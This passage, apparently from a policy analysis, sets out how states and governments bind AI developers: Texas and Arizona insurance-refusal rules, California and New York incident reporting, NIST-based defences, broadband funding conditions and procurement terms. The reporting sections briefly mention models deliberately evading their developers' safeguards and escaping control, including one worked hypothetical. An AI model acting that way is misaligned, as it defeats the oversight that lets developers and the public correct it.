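For the older patient, a qualified clinician can review the records, agree with the software and issue the refusal. If the company handled the younger patient's request this way, it would probably violate Texas law, because the software would have partly made the decision. The company could avoid this by sending every request the software couldn't approve to a doctor, without a recommendation from the software. Texas's insurance commissioner may at any time inspect how the company uses the software for the younger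 patient, but has no such power under this chapter over the WISeR contract.

The answer depends more on the patients' insurance coverage than on their ages. If the 70-year-old had a Medicare Advantage plan, a separate federal rule would require a physician or other qualified professional to review a refusal. Employer coverage could also change the answer for the younger patient, because the Texas chapter does not apply to the terms or benefits of employee plans defined by federal law.

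Since July, Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version would have banned AI denials outright, but the enacted text doesn't mention AI, so it seems to allow software to recommend a denial.

Unlike the Texas chapter, the bill does not expressly exempt federal Medicare contracts. But it applies to a "health care insurer", and *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), from the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, describes the bill's target as commercial insurance. The bill almost certainly does not cover a WISeR contractor reviewing a claim on the federal government's own programme.

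| Patient's cover | May software refuse alone? | May software recommend refusal to a human reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare, either state | No | Apparently yes |
| Texas-regulated insurance | No | Probably not |
| Arizona-regulated insurance | No | Yes, if the medical director exercises independent judgment |

If Texas removed its exemption and applied its ban equally to all reviewers, the ban would not discriminate against federal contractors, and a WISeR company could comply by leaving refusals entirely to clinicians. But these companies help decide what the federal government pays. Hanson quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the launch notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to them. A court could decide that Texas was regulating a federal payment decision, or obstructing a test that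 Congress had authorised. The federal side seems to have the better argument. Its argument would be even stronger against a law aimed only at WISeR contractors, which would resemble Washington's law for Hanford workers.

The anti-commandeering rule doesn't help the states either, because WISeR relies on federal contractors and requires nothing from state officials.

Use of the targeted services fell quickly, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports the same study's finding that, in the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% compared with other states, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included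 patients without Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. Procedure counts also can't show how many of the procedures no longer performed would have helped patients.

The evidence of delay is fairly strong. On 6 February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. Later that month, CMS learned that Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters at all. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. An Arizona patient waiting for one of those letters could not have relied on the state's insurance law to get it, even if the new act had been in force.

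These CMS letters became public through a lawsuit by the advocacy group EFF. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier release of about 1,000 pages as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Doctors and patients had already complained of errors and red tape to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. EFF sued for records, so its case will not settle whether a state can regulate the contractors.

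Congress has more control over the WISeR pilot than the six states do. On 16 July, the Senate voted along party lines against an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The stopgap spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December, so Congress could stop it in the next spending bill.

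## Binding laws that accept a voluntary standard as compliance

A state can also write federal guidance into its own law. Its legislature can let a company satisfy a state duty by following the guidance, or give the company a defence in court for having followed it. This effect comes only from state law. The federal agency that wrote the guidance still can't enforce it, but the state may be able to. The EU's presumption of conformity is similar, except that the upper tier both makes the binding law and requests the standards.

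Accepting a voluntary standard as compliance is most useful where states impose similar duties on different schedules. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the New York law as adding another unique state standard. If both states accepted the same federal document, a developer could follow one procedure for both.

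### California's federal alternative

California's reporting duty is in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, next to the section that makes large developers follow the frameworks they write. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

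In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, subdivisions (h) to (j) let a developer meet these duties through a federal document instead. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate the document by regulation. The office "may" do so, so a developer can ask for a designation but probably can't compel one.

The document can be a federal law, a regulation or nonbinding guidance. It must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would fail the first condition because it sets no deadline for reporting an incident to a government.

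The phrase "substantially equivalent" leaves the office some room for judgement. It could perhaps accept a 16-day limit in a document that required much more detailed reports, but it could hardly accept a 60-day limit. It would also have to compare which incidents each set of rules covers, because a two-day federal deadline would be of little use to California if it applied only to stolen model weights.

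Designation has no effect for a developer until it declares to the office that it intends to comply through the document. The law then deems the developer compliant with section 22757.13 "to the extent" that it meets the document's standards, so a developer that meets the document's deadline but leaves out half of the required information is only partly protected. The protection covers only that section. A large developer must still publish its safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, because those duties are in section 22757.12.

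Once a developer has made the declaration, failing to meet the designated document "shall constitute a violation" of California's law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. If two companies missed the same deadline in federal guidance and only one had filed a declaration, only that company would break California law by missing it.

A developer can withdraw its declaration, and the section sets no notice period. A developer that has opted in to a 48-hour limit and realises after 40 hours that it will be late could try to withdraw and use the rest of California's 15 days. This has a decent chance of working before the 48 hours are up, but very little afterwards, because the violation would already have occurred. The words that end the protection on withdrawal do not appear in the clause on violations, so it is slightly unclear whether withdrawal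 also ends the duty to follow the document. A court would probably find that it does, since it would make little sense to hold a company to a document that no longer protects it.

The office must revoke a designation when the document no longer meets the conditions. Developers that relied on it must then again follow California's ordinary reporting rules.

### New York's extra copy

New York's RAISE Act follows California's clauses almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the act on 27 March 2026. They gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in that department will receive incident reports and decide whether to designate federal documents.

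*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Subdivisions (8) to (10) cover designation, declaration, deemed compliance, violation and revocation. They differ from California's provisions mainly in which rule the federal document has to match and in what the state gets to see.

New York's 72-hour clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. These starting points matter when an official compares a federal document with state law. A federal limit of 48 hours would be weaker than New York's 72 if the federal clock started only after the developer had finished an internal investigation. The report could then arrive weeks later than New York's rule allows, and the office should refuse to designate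 the document.

In New York, a developer that uses the federal route must also send the state a copy of any incident report the federal standard requires, at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. California has no such clause, so a developer that uses the federal route there could report to a federal agency alone. California's emergency office might then learn of the incident only if the agency or the developer shared it.

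Because of that gap, California's annual incident reports could leave out many of the most serious incidents if the largest developers used the federal route. From 1 January 2027, the California office must report each year to the legislature and the governor, in anonymised form, on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later, and the copies should prevent this problem there. The extra work for developers seems small, since they will already have written the incident report.

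### No designated document so far

Neither state appears to have designated anything. California's page for people filing reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the state's portal and mentions no federal alternative. New York's designation clauses are not yet in force.

There may also be no suitable reporting standard to designate. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, announced the resulting report, which does not set a reporting standard, and listed sharing information about incidents as an area for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the White House now requires agencies to use for AI.)

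The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September doesn't fill the gap either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees that review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Even if a state treated the accord as a federal guidance document, the accord would need to include a standard for incident reporting, and neither account mentions one.

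### A report at hour 60

Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance in 2027 that sets a 10-day deadline for developers to report serious incidents. The guidance covers the same incidents as the two state laws, starts the reporting period no later than they do, and keeps the 24-hour limit for emergencies. California could designate the guidance as a way to comply because 10 days is stricter than its own 15-day deadline, but New York could not because its deadline is 72 hours.

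If the guidance set a 48-hour limit instead, both states could designate it, but the emergency rule would still be necessary. Without that rule, a developer could take two days to report an incident that was about to kill someone, although both state laws allow only one day.

Now suppose that both states designate the 48-hour guidance. A large developer discovers at 9 am on a Monday that one of its models has evaded its safeguards, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident but does not put anyone in immediate danger. It reports the incident at 9 pm on Wednesday, 60 hours later. Whether it has broken state law depends on where it has opted in to the guidance:

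| Where the developer has opted in | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | On time, since the limit is 15 days | On time, since the limit is 72 hours |
| California only | Violation, 12 hours late | On time |
| Both states | Violation, 12 hours late | Violation, 12 hours late |

The table assumes that the developer reports directly to any state in which it hasn't opted in. In California, a developer that opted in breaks the law if it hasn't reported within 48 hours, even though the statute's own deadline is 13 days later. It can't defend a later report as early under the ordinary rule, because it chose to have the state judge it by the guidance.

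A developer would therefore need a good reason to opt in. If it plans to report to the federal agency anyway, opting in saves it a separate report to California. It saves less in New York, where the state gets a copy regardless. A cautious developer could follow the 48-hour guidance without filing a declaration and send each state its own report. If it then ran 12 hours late, it would still be on time under both states' ordinary limits. That margin seems worth the extra paperwork, so many developers might not opt in even if a suitable document existed.

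### NIST-based defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado made NIST's guidance part of an affirmative defence. A company that proves the facts the defence requires escapes liability even though the state has shown a violation. If the company does not follow the guidance, it may lose the defence, but that failure does not itself break state law.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act became law in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. The Texas Lawbook describes a defence for companies that discover violations in certain ways, such as through testing, feedback from others, or substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to its AI Risk Management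 Framework. The profile describes risks particular to systems that generate text, images and other content, and suggests actions to manage them.

Lawyers summarise the Texas defence differently. The Texas Lawbook describes complying with the profile as one way a company may discover its violation. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents compliance as a separate ground, so a company that followed the profile could escape liability without having found the problem itself. A company would be wise to assume the narrower version and keep records of its own reviews.

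Jackson Walker says that companies can also use another nationally or internationally recognised risk framework. This helps a lender whose credit-scoring model generates no text or images, because a generative AI profile fits such a model poorly. The company may also avoid court, because the Texas attorney general must give it written notice and 60 days to fix the violation before suing.

Colorado's 2024 act would have let deployers demonstrate the reasonable care it required by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Like the EU's presumption for harmonised standards, this would have made it easier to prove compliance with a duty that the law stated in general terms.

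The act also contained an affirmative defence, which was more demanding than the Texas one. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, the company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest version of the NIST framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or with an accepted alternative. A company that followed both documents but first learned from the attorney general that its hiring model was biased would not have qualified.

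No company ever used this defence, because Colorado repealed the 2024 act before it took effect. The replacement has no defence based on NIST. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), the new act instead gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after notice from the attorney general.

Companies lost less than this suggests. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duties that legislators removed along with the defence, including the duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments and the risk management programme. Companies have little need to prove reasonable care now that the act no longer requires it. But the repeal also removed a legal reason to follow NIST's framework, and a 60-day cure period gives companies less reason to look for problems before the state finds them.

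| State law | Voluntary document | If a company follows it | If a company falls short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York reporting rules | Any designated federal document (none so far) | It satisfies the reporting duty, if it has opted in | It violates state law, if it has opted in |
| Texas's 2025 act | Latest NIST Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | It may have a defence | It may lose the defence, but the state must still prove a violation |
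| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Latest NIST framework plus ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted alternative | It could have had a defence after curing the violation | It would have lost the defence |
| Colorado's 2026 act | None | No special effect | No special effect |

### What happens when the federal document changes

The main objection to these laws is that a federal agency can change what a state law means without any vote in the state. A state that adopts "the latest version" of a federal document also accepts versions that have not been written yet. The objection is stronger for guidance, because an agency can usually rewrite it without the public procedure that a regulation requires.

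On 23 July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which was still due to take effect, relied on the latest version of the same framework. A president who opposed the act could therefore order changes to the document Colorado would use to judge companies' precautions.

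So far the order has had little visible effect on the text. NIST's website lists a revision of *AI RMF 1.0* (January 2023) as in progress, but NIST does not appear to have published one in the more than 16 months since the instruction.

It is also hard to predict how much a revision would matter. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. If NIST deleted the references to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept this passage, companies would still have to look for bias to follow the framework. If NIST removed both, a company could follow the latest version without testing for bias.

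The Action Plan's instruction to revise NIST's framework affects the Texas defence less directly, because the defence names the Generative AI Profile instead. NIST could revise the framework and leave the profile alone. But the profile treats harmful bias and information integrity as separate risks, so a similar revision could change much of it. A company in Texas could then stop testing for those risks and still claim to comply substantially with the latest version.

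Even a new name for the framework could cause some trouble. On the same day as the accord, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents other than statutes. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies don't have to rewrite existing documents, and that state laws and contracts will go on using the old term. NIST has renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework under its original title. If the revised version had a new title, a company might have to argue that this document was the latest version of the one named in the state law. A court would probably agree if the succession were clear, but a legislature could avoid the question by adding "or its successor" to the law.

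### Fixed and current versions

A legislature can largely avoid the objection by adopting a particular edition of the standard. Lawyers call this static incorporation by reference, while adopting whatever version is current is called dynamic incorporation. With a fixed edition, state officials know what they have accepted, and later federal changes have no effect until the state adopts them. However, someone has to keep the reference up to date. For example, a rulemaking notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's *2026 Notice Register No. 16 Z April 17 2026* (2026) adopts the 2026–27 edition of the state's guide for auditing schools. California will need to adopt another edition for the following school year.

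Section 22757.13 does not specify whether a designation covers later versions of the federal document. California's rules generally require an agency that incorporates a document into a regulation to identify it by title and date, so a designation seems more likely to cover only a single version. The emergency office might argue that designating a document differs from incorporating it, but naming a dated edition would be safer.

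The choice could decide a case. Suppose the federal agency extends the limit in its 48-hour guidance to 30 days on 1 March 2028, while the guidance is still designated, and California's office does not revoke the designation until 1 September. In June, a developer that has opted in reports an incident after 20 days. If the designation covers only the original edition, the developer has missed the deadline by 18 days. If it follows the current text, the law deems the developer compliant, although the report came five days later than California's ordinary rule allows. The duty to revoke would protect the public only from September.

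State constitutions also limit how much lawmaking a legislature can delegate. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), California's Supreme Court observed that a state may adopt another government's existing rules, but that adopting its future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation. But in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the same court allowed a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra would have made the basic policy choice itself, and Los Angeles, which had to pay its own firefighters, had good reason not to set wages too high.

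California's designation clause should pass this test fairly easily. The legislature chose the baseline and the conditions, and each document needs approval from a state office, which must withdraw it if the document becomes too weak. A "latest version" clause has fewer safeguards, since no state official reviews the new text before it takes effect. The reasoning about Los Angeles also fits NIST less well, because the federal government has no comparable stake in keeping state AI laws effective and its stated policy is to challenge many of them.

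Delegation is easier to defend when the outside document can only help the company. A Texas business that dislikes a new version of the profile can ignore it, use another recognised framework, or rely on its other defences. Under California's clause, a developer that finds a revised federal document too strict can withdraw its declaration. But if a revision weakened the document, a person injured by an AI system could not stop the company from relying on it, so the state's power to review and reject new versions matters more to the public than to developers.

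California was more cautious about the definitions that decide which companies its law covers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update terms such as "frontier model". The department must align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the purposes of the California act, but it only has to consider federal guidance. Its recommendations go to the legislature, so a new federal definition can't change who has to obey the California law until legislators vote to adopt it.

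## Binding terms attached to public money and contracts

A government that lacks the votes or the power to legislate can still bind others if they consent. It can give another tier of government money on conditions, which in a federation mostly bind states, or write terms into its AI purchase contracts, which mostly bind vendors. The Trump administration has tried both methods while Congress has left state AI laws in place.

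### The broadband condition

The largest sum involved comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. In 2025 NTIA made states choose their builders again under rules that favoured the lowest bid. As a result, about half the budget is left over, $21 billion of $42.45 billion according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Officials call this money "non-deployment" funds because the states' approved construction plans don't need it.

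Executive Order 14365 uses this money as leverage. Section 5(a), in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave Commerce 90 days to issue a policy notice. The notice was to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It would apply to states whose laws appeared in Commerce's separate review of state AI laws. The ban does not cover money for the construction plans.

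Section 5(b) covers far more programmes, but it only requires each agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The agreement would not repeal the law, and if the law allows private lawsuits, state officials' promise not to enforce it would probably not stop those suits.

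Commerce missed the March deadline for its list of onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that the policy notice was still missing in late September, and neither document appears to have come out since. NTIA published a notice on 3 September, but it only opened a new construction round for homes and businesses that the earlier bidding had left out. NTIA told Neenan that guidance on other uses would not follow right away (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

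No state is publicly known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. But Roll Call reports that the missing guidance is delaying the use of up to $21 billion by every state, including those with no AI laws. States with several AI laws can't find out whether they are ineligible.

### Effects on state bills

The condition has influenced legislators even though Commerce has never issued it. In Missouri, about $900 million was at stake, the difference between the state's $1.7 billion allocation and its $814 million construction plan.

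Republican state senator Joe Nicola had proposed that a person or organisation should always be liable for harm an AI system causes. Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports that a fellow Republican read Trump's whole order aloud during the Senate debate. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but told the newspaper the broadband money was the main reason for opposition. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a White House official told Nicola the bill was too broad and some penalties "a bit steep". Nicola was soon working on an eleventh version of the bill.

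The radio station KXCV (2026) reported that the Missouri Senate eventually passed the bill. A House committee unanimously rejected it in May. The Columbia Missourian reported that a conservative advocacy group and the state chamber of commerce objected to the bill's breadth and drafting, and Nicola blamed technology lobbyists. The funding threat clearly delayed the bill and probably softened it, but there is little evidence that the threat caused its defeat.

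Tennessee is even weaker evidence. State senator Ken Yager announced on 7 April that the White House had called about his bill on frontier models and child safety, and he offered an amendment at its suggestion. Accounts of the result differ. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes an amendment that removed the frontier-model rules. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a later version that still covered developers with revenue above $500 million but defined catastrophic risk more narrowly.

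Tennessee's House passed its version 94–0 on 16 April, a day after the Senate sent the companion bill back to committee (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). The session ended a week later, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), apparently without a Senate vote. None of these accounts links the changes in the bill to broadband money, so the case shows that a phone call from the White House can change a bill but offers little evidence about funding conditions.

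In the clearest case, Louisiana legislators withdrew AI bills after hearing that the administration opposed them and might withhold BEAD money. "We stand to lose a lot of money", Democratic state senator Jay Luneau said in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). *Trump curbs state AI regs*, a newsletter by LaRose (2026), reports that at least a third of nearly 20 proposals were dropped.

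These legislators may have overestimated the risk. NTIA's chief of staff said in March that the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026)). Legislators elsewhere were less worried. ABC News reported that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But without a list of those laws NTIA would target, a rural senator in Missouri had to guess whether a liability bill was "onerous", and a wrong guess could have cost the state $900 million.

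### Limits on the spending power

The condition is a good deterrent because it is vague, but that vagueness would also make it harder to defend in court. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, even on matters it could not order states to regulate. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court required such conditions to serve the general welfare, to be unambiguous, to relate to the federal interest in the programme and not to make states violate the Constitution. It added that financial pressure could be great enough to amount to compulsion.

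The rule that funding conditions must be clear comes from *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a "bill of rights" in a federal funding statute. The Court compared such statutes to contracts, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms, and found that Congress had not clearly made those rights a condition of the money. The BEAD statute has no condition about AI laws, and states joined the programme years before the order. NTIA could answer that the leftover money has not yet been awarded, so a notice issued now would warn states in time. Such a notice would help only if it named the laws or defined "onerous" much more precisely than the order does.

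**Relatedness.** In *Dole*, the drinking age was closely linked to highway funding because young people who crossed state lines to drink then drove home on the highways. The link between AI liability and laying fibre is much looser. The order directs Commerce to explain how varied state AI laws threaten BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that need them. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* quotes a commentator who took this as an attempt to satisfy the relatedness requirement. The argument is weak, though courts have rarely struck down a condition on this ground.

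States would probably lose a claim of coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened to withhold all Medicaid money, over 10% of an average state's budget, from states that did not expand the programme, and the Court held that this was coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), where the Court upheld the funding condition, the state stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget. Missouri's $900 million is a one-time sum equal to slightly under 2% of the roughly $50 billion the state spends in a year, which is much closer to the share in *Dole*.

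Their best argument is that Congress never imposed the condition. The spending power belongs to Congress, and the president can't add terms that it did not authorise. A federal appeals court relied on this principle in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) when it ruled against an order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities. NTIA may approve further uses of BEAD money that it finds necessary for the programme's goals, but that power concerns what states buy, not which laws they pass. The order's limiting phrase about federal law could therefore leave very little of the condition in force.

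The anti-commandeering rule does not protect states from funding conditions, because a state can refuse the money. California is testing whether it can take the money and dispute the terms. In November it became the last state to accept BEAD construction funds, receiving $1.4 billion. The terms require states to stop enforcing rules that affect broadband prices and net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all websites and apps equally (Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The restriction lasts 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*.

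California's utilities commission wrote to Commerce that the BEAD terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. If California enforces its rules anyway, Commerce could try to withhold or recover the money, and a court might have to apply *Pennhurst* to the wording. The dispute does not involve AI, but states would learn from its outcome how much risk they take by signing under protest.

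### How federal purchasing rules reach vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has issued two memoranda on buying AI. Like other internal directives, they bind federal agencies but not vendors such as OpenAI or Google. Their requirements bind a vendor only once an agency writes them into a contract that the vendor signs.

M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. Agencies must negotiate terms that stop a vendor from training commercially available models on non-public government data without explicit consent. They must also guard against being locked in to one supplier and make sure they can monitor a system's performance.

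M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an earlier order by Trump against "woke AI". It requires the large language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors must provide basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The earlier order also requires contracts to let the agency charge a vendor for removing a model if the vendor breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem.

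A federal agency can set a standard of truthful output for a model it buys, though the FTC can't impose a similar standard on the whole industry through a policy statement. The agency can withhold payment or end the contract if the vendor falls short. A vendor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid may also face a fraud suit.

If the contracting officer leaves a term out of the contract, the vendor usually isn't bound by it. US courts sometimes read a missing clause into a federal contract, following *G.L. Christian* (1963), if the clause is important and procurement regulations make it mandatory. A memorandum telling agencies to negotiate suitable terms is a much weaker basis for doing so. Buying through a reseller can also limit the terms an agency gets, because the reseller can safely promise only what the developer has promised it.

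### The same model on different terms

Suppose a vendor sells the same language model to a federal benefits office and a state benefits department. The federal terms below follow the memoranda, and the state terms are invented.

| Subject | Federal contract | State contract | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Not for commercial models, unless the agency consents | Allowed, in return for a discount | Keep federal data separate |
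| Updates | Notice before new AI features | 60 days' notice, with the old version available meanwhile | Run two versions, or delay the update for both customers |
| Bias | No deliberately encoded ideological judgments | Correct large differences between groups in the advice given | Make the correction only in the state's version |

The vendor can meet all these terms, but if it runs only one version, the state's 60-day rule also delays the federal office, which never agreed to it. The bias terms are harder to combine. The federal office could allege a breach if the vendor corrected the shared model, but probably would not if the vendor corrected only the state's own configuration. If the state insisted on retraining the shared model, the vendor might have to build a second one or give up a customer. The federal contract would not ordinarily override the state one, so a vendor that made incompatible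 promises could owe damages under either.

States have more freedom as buyers than as regulators. Even Executive Order 14365, which called for Congress to preempt some state AI laws, exempted those on state procurement and use of AI. But a state can't use its purchasing to punish conduct unrelated to what it buys. In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to do business with companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was in effect regulating labour relations. A state may require accuracy tests for a model it is buying, but a boycott of any developer that sold an untested model to someone else would be much harder to defend legally.

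### Model clauses in the EU and Australia

European and Australian buyers can start from optional published clauses. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission released the current EU model clauses in March 2025, building on terms developed by the city of Amsterdam. The full version is for high-risk systems and closely follows the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight, while a lighter version is for other systems. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which still needs to cover payment, liability and intellectual property.

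The clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The Italian town that bought benefits software in 2026 may have to wait until August 2030 for the Act's duties to cover that software. If it had attached the full clauses, the vendor would have owed the town much the same duties from the day the contract began. But a small town may lack the bargaining power to get the clauses or the staff to check the vendor's documents.

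Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Commonwealth government on technology, publishes AI clauses that agencies can adapt. The clauses cover both the purchase of AI systems and suppliers' use of AI to deliver other services. The EU clauses focus on the system being bought, so they would be less useful if a consultant used a chatbot to draft a report without telling the agency.

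In 2025, for example, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of a fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars after a report it had written for the federal employment department, partly with AI, turned out to contain invented references. A clause requiring the supplier to disclose its use of AI would have given the department a chance to set checks in advance, but the department would have had to put that clause in the contract. Unlike OMB's memoranda, the Australian clauses do not themselves oblige an agency to seek particular terms.

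### People outside the agreement

Deloitte's report concerned an automated system for penalising unemployed people who did not meet their obligations. The refund went to the department, and the contract, like most, gave those people no claim to it. If a model wrongly rejected a benefits applicant, the applicant would normally have to bring a claim under discrimination, privacy or administrative law, even if the vendor had broken its promise to test the model.

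Funding conditions have a similar gap. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not sue South Carolina for breaking a Medicaid condition that let them choose any qualified provider. The usual remedy is for the federal government to withhold money, which may hurt the same patients. Congress can let people sue, but only if it says so clearly. For example, people can sue over intentional race discrimination by an organisation that takes federal money, which would include a hospital that deliberately used a discriminatory model.

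Companies and governments can also avoid these terms by declining the money or the sale. A developer with no government customers has no obligations under OMB's memoranda, and a state that can do without non-deployment funds can ignore the BEAD condition. If they accept, most duties last only as long as the agreement. A state that had promised not to enforce its AI law could resume enforcing it when the grant period ended. Buyers can make some duties last longer, such as deleting government data, but a vendor's duty to monitor a model for bias would normally end with the contract, even if officials kept relying on decisions the model had helped them make.

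## Common principles and separate assessments in Australian governments

Australia's nine governments have agreed on principles for the AI they use, but they have not agreed to accept each other's assessments. A vendor that sells one product to several of them can therefore face several assessments based on much the same principles. An agreement between the governments could oblige each of them to accept the others' assessments of an AI model.

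### How the national framework left the rules to each government

New South Wales acted first, launching an AI review process in March 2022 that it made mandatory for all its departments and agencies. *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the process. The state was already using AI to help maintain trains and protect hospital patients from sepsis.

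Officials from the Commonwealth, states and territories then worked on a national version. The Department of Finance later released a draft, the National AI Working Group's *Initial National Framework for AI Assurance*, under freedom of information law. In the draft, the officials wrote that they hoped to apply a similar standard of risk assessment across governments and avoid the cost of each government developing its own process. They also wrote that jurisdictions "are expected to implement these processes and principles".

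Ministers published the final version on 21 June 2024. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) also promises a nationally consistent approach, but its introduction leaves "jurisdictions to develop specific policies and guidance" that suit their own laws and operations. The introduction does not include the expectation that they would implement agreed processes.

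This change would have had a limited effect. The draft also told governments to use judgement and adjust to their own context, and it set no penalty for a government that did not follow it. At most, the stronger wording would have given officials in one state better grounds to ask why another state's process differed.

If governments had adopted common processes, their assessments would have been easier to reuse. All nine governments can agree that AI should be fair, for example, but still put different questions about fairness on their forms, rate the same answers differently, and send different systems to an expert committee.

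### New South Wales's automatic triggers

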